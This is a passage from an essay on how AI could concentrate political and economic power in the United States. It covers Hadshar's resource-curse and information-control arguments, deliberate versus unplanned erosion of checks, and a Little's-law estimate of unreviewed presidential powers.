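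*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. The criticism is fair, because people who see their incomes and influence shrinking have good reason to vote for politicians who promise to slow AI down, and they would have years to do so. For the drift to continue, voters would have to miss what was happening, disagree about the remedy, or fear falling behind a rival country.

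Hadshar told 80,000 Hours about two such routes. The economic one resembles the "resource curse", the tendency of governments funded by oil or diamonds to neglect their citizens. If most government revenue came from a few AI companies, politicians would depend much less on everyone else, and people without jobs couldn't strike. Hadshar expects governments to share some of the wealth, but thinks people living on payments from the state would have little leverage if it turned against them.

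Norway is a counterexample, since it grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. Its institutions were already strong, which may have kept it safe, in which case the United States has some grounds for optimism. But Hadshar notes that oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's government revenue, compared with roughly 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea. If Norway was safe because its share was low, its experience would not be reassuring for a country that drew nearly all its revenue from AI.

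The other route Hadshar describes is influence over how people understand the world. Events may move so fast that journalists, judges and voters need AI to filter the news, and whoever builds the filter can shape what they notice. Qureshi objected that people have proved harder to mislead than many experts feared and still get most of their news from established outlets. Hadshar accepted that AI might make people better informed by making facts easier to check, but she worries that governments and large companies will have much better tools than everyone else.

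In the American future she describes, elections continue. Party committees choose candidates with the help of AI supplied by large technology companies, so the candidates tend to suit those companies. Candidates compete by promising voters larger payments, and most voters are content because they are getting richer. A small group of oligarchs settles foreign policy and investment. Because nobody cancels an election, no single event forces judges or soldiers to decide whether to resist.

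The history of the presidency is limited evidence about this danger, because every president has governed a country that needed its people's labour, taxes and military service. It doesn't show what happens when that need disappears. The checks in that history also apply mostly to officials. Congress can't impeach the owner of the leading AI company, and voters can't remove them. Restraining such a company might even require the kind of strong president Schlesinger admired.

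Researchers haven't settled which of these dangers is largest. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar writes that some worry mainly about people who deliberately seek power, and others about economic forces that favour a few people whether or not those people seek power. She calls her account an interim overview rather than a consensus view.

### Slow plans and fast accidents

Hadshar thinks that whether a loss of power is deliberate or unplanned matters more than whether it is sudden or gradual. In *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of notes prompted by exchanges with Nora Ammann, one of Kulveit's co-authors, she gives two examples that don't fit the usual division, one deliberate but gradual and the other unplanned but fast. In the first, politicians might follow a ten-year plan to weaken a democracy and then take it over. In the second, competing companies might release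 extremely persuasive AI before anybody had built defences against it, and much of the public could lose touch with reality within months. She adds that most cases will probably be partly deliberate and partly unplanned.

The distinction is useful because American checks are mainly designed to deal with individual wrongdoers. Congress impeaches a person, prosecutors look for intent, and voters remove an incumbent. Nixon fell because a tape showed what he had meant to do. If nobody planned the outcome, there is no evidence of intent to find, and removing one official changes little. Rules, audits and limits that expire automatically would help more.

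However, it can be hard to tell whether growth in executive power is part of a plan. A patient plan looks like ordinary politics until late, as it did to many people in Turkey. The Supreme Court's immunity decision makes it even harder to tell, because it limits how far judges can examine a president's motives. And much of the growth that Schlesinger described was deliberate at each step, though no one had planned the result.

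Slow growth can also make a later seizure easier. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that a head of state would find it easier to take power if democratic institutions had already weakened. Suppose checks would have a 90 percent chance of stopping an open seizure today, but each of five lawful steps, such as automating an agency or firing its inspector general, lowers that chance by ten percentage points. Suppose also that opponents have a 10 percent chance of blocking each step, and that one defeat ends the plan. The president then has a 59 percent chance of completing all five steps and, after that, a 60 percent chance of seizing power. The whole plan has about a 35 percent chance of success, compared with 10 percent for an immediate attempt. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a country's ability to stop a seizure could decline while its record of stopping them remained excellent.

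AI could also speed up the growth of executive power. The United States has held nineteen presidential elections since Truman sent troops to Korea, and each gave voters a chance to object to how far the president's war power had grown. Hadshar notes that if change came much faster than elections, formal checks could fail even without anyone planning it.

Little's law, a result from queueing theory, can be used to estimate how many disputed presidential powers are awaiting review. The average number waiting equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one waits. If a president gains one disputed power a year and the checks take two years to deal with each, about two will be waiting at any time. If AI helps the president gain one a month and the checks still take two years, about twenty-four will be waiting. Even if the checks eventually reversed every one, the president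 would always hold about two dozen powers that nobody had yet ruled on, and could use them against the reviewers.

The executive already moves faster than the courts that check it. The Pentagon's AI platform went live within two months of the order to build it, while the courts took about a year to stop Trump's emergency tariffs.

Faster growth in executive power might be easier to notice, though. Changes that can escape attention over forty years may attract it if they happen within one presidential term. Trump's rush of executive orders in 2025 drew hundreds of lawsuits, but his opponents could read those orders on the day he signed them. If a president gained the same powers through updates to agencies' software, opponents might not know there was anything to challenge.
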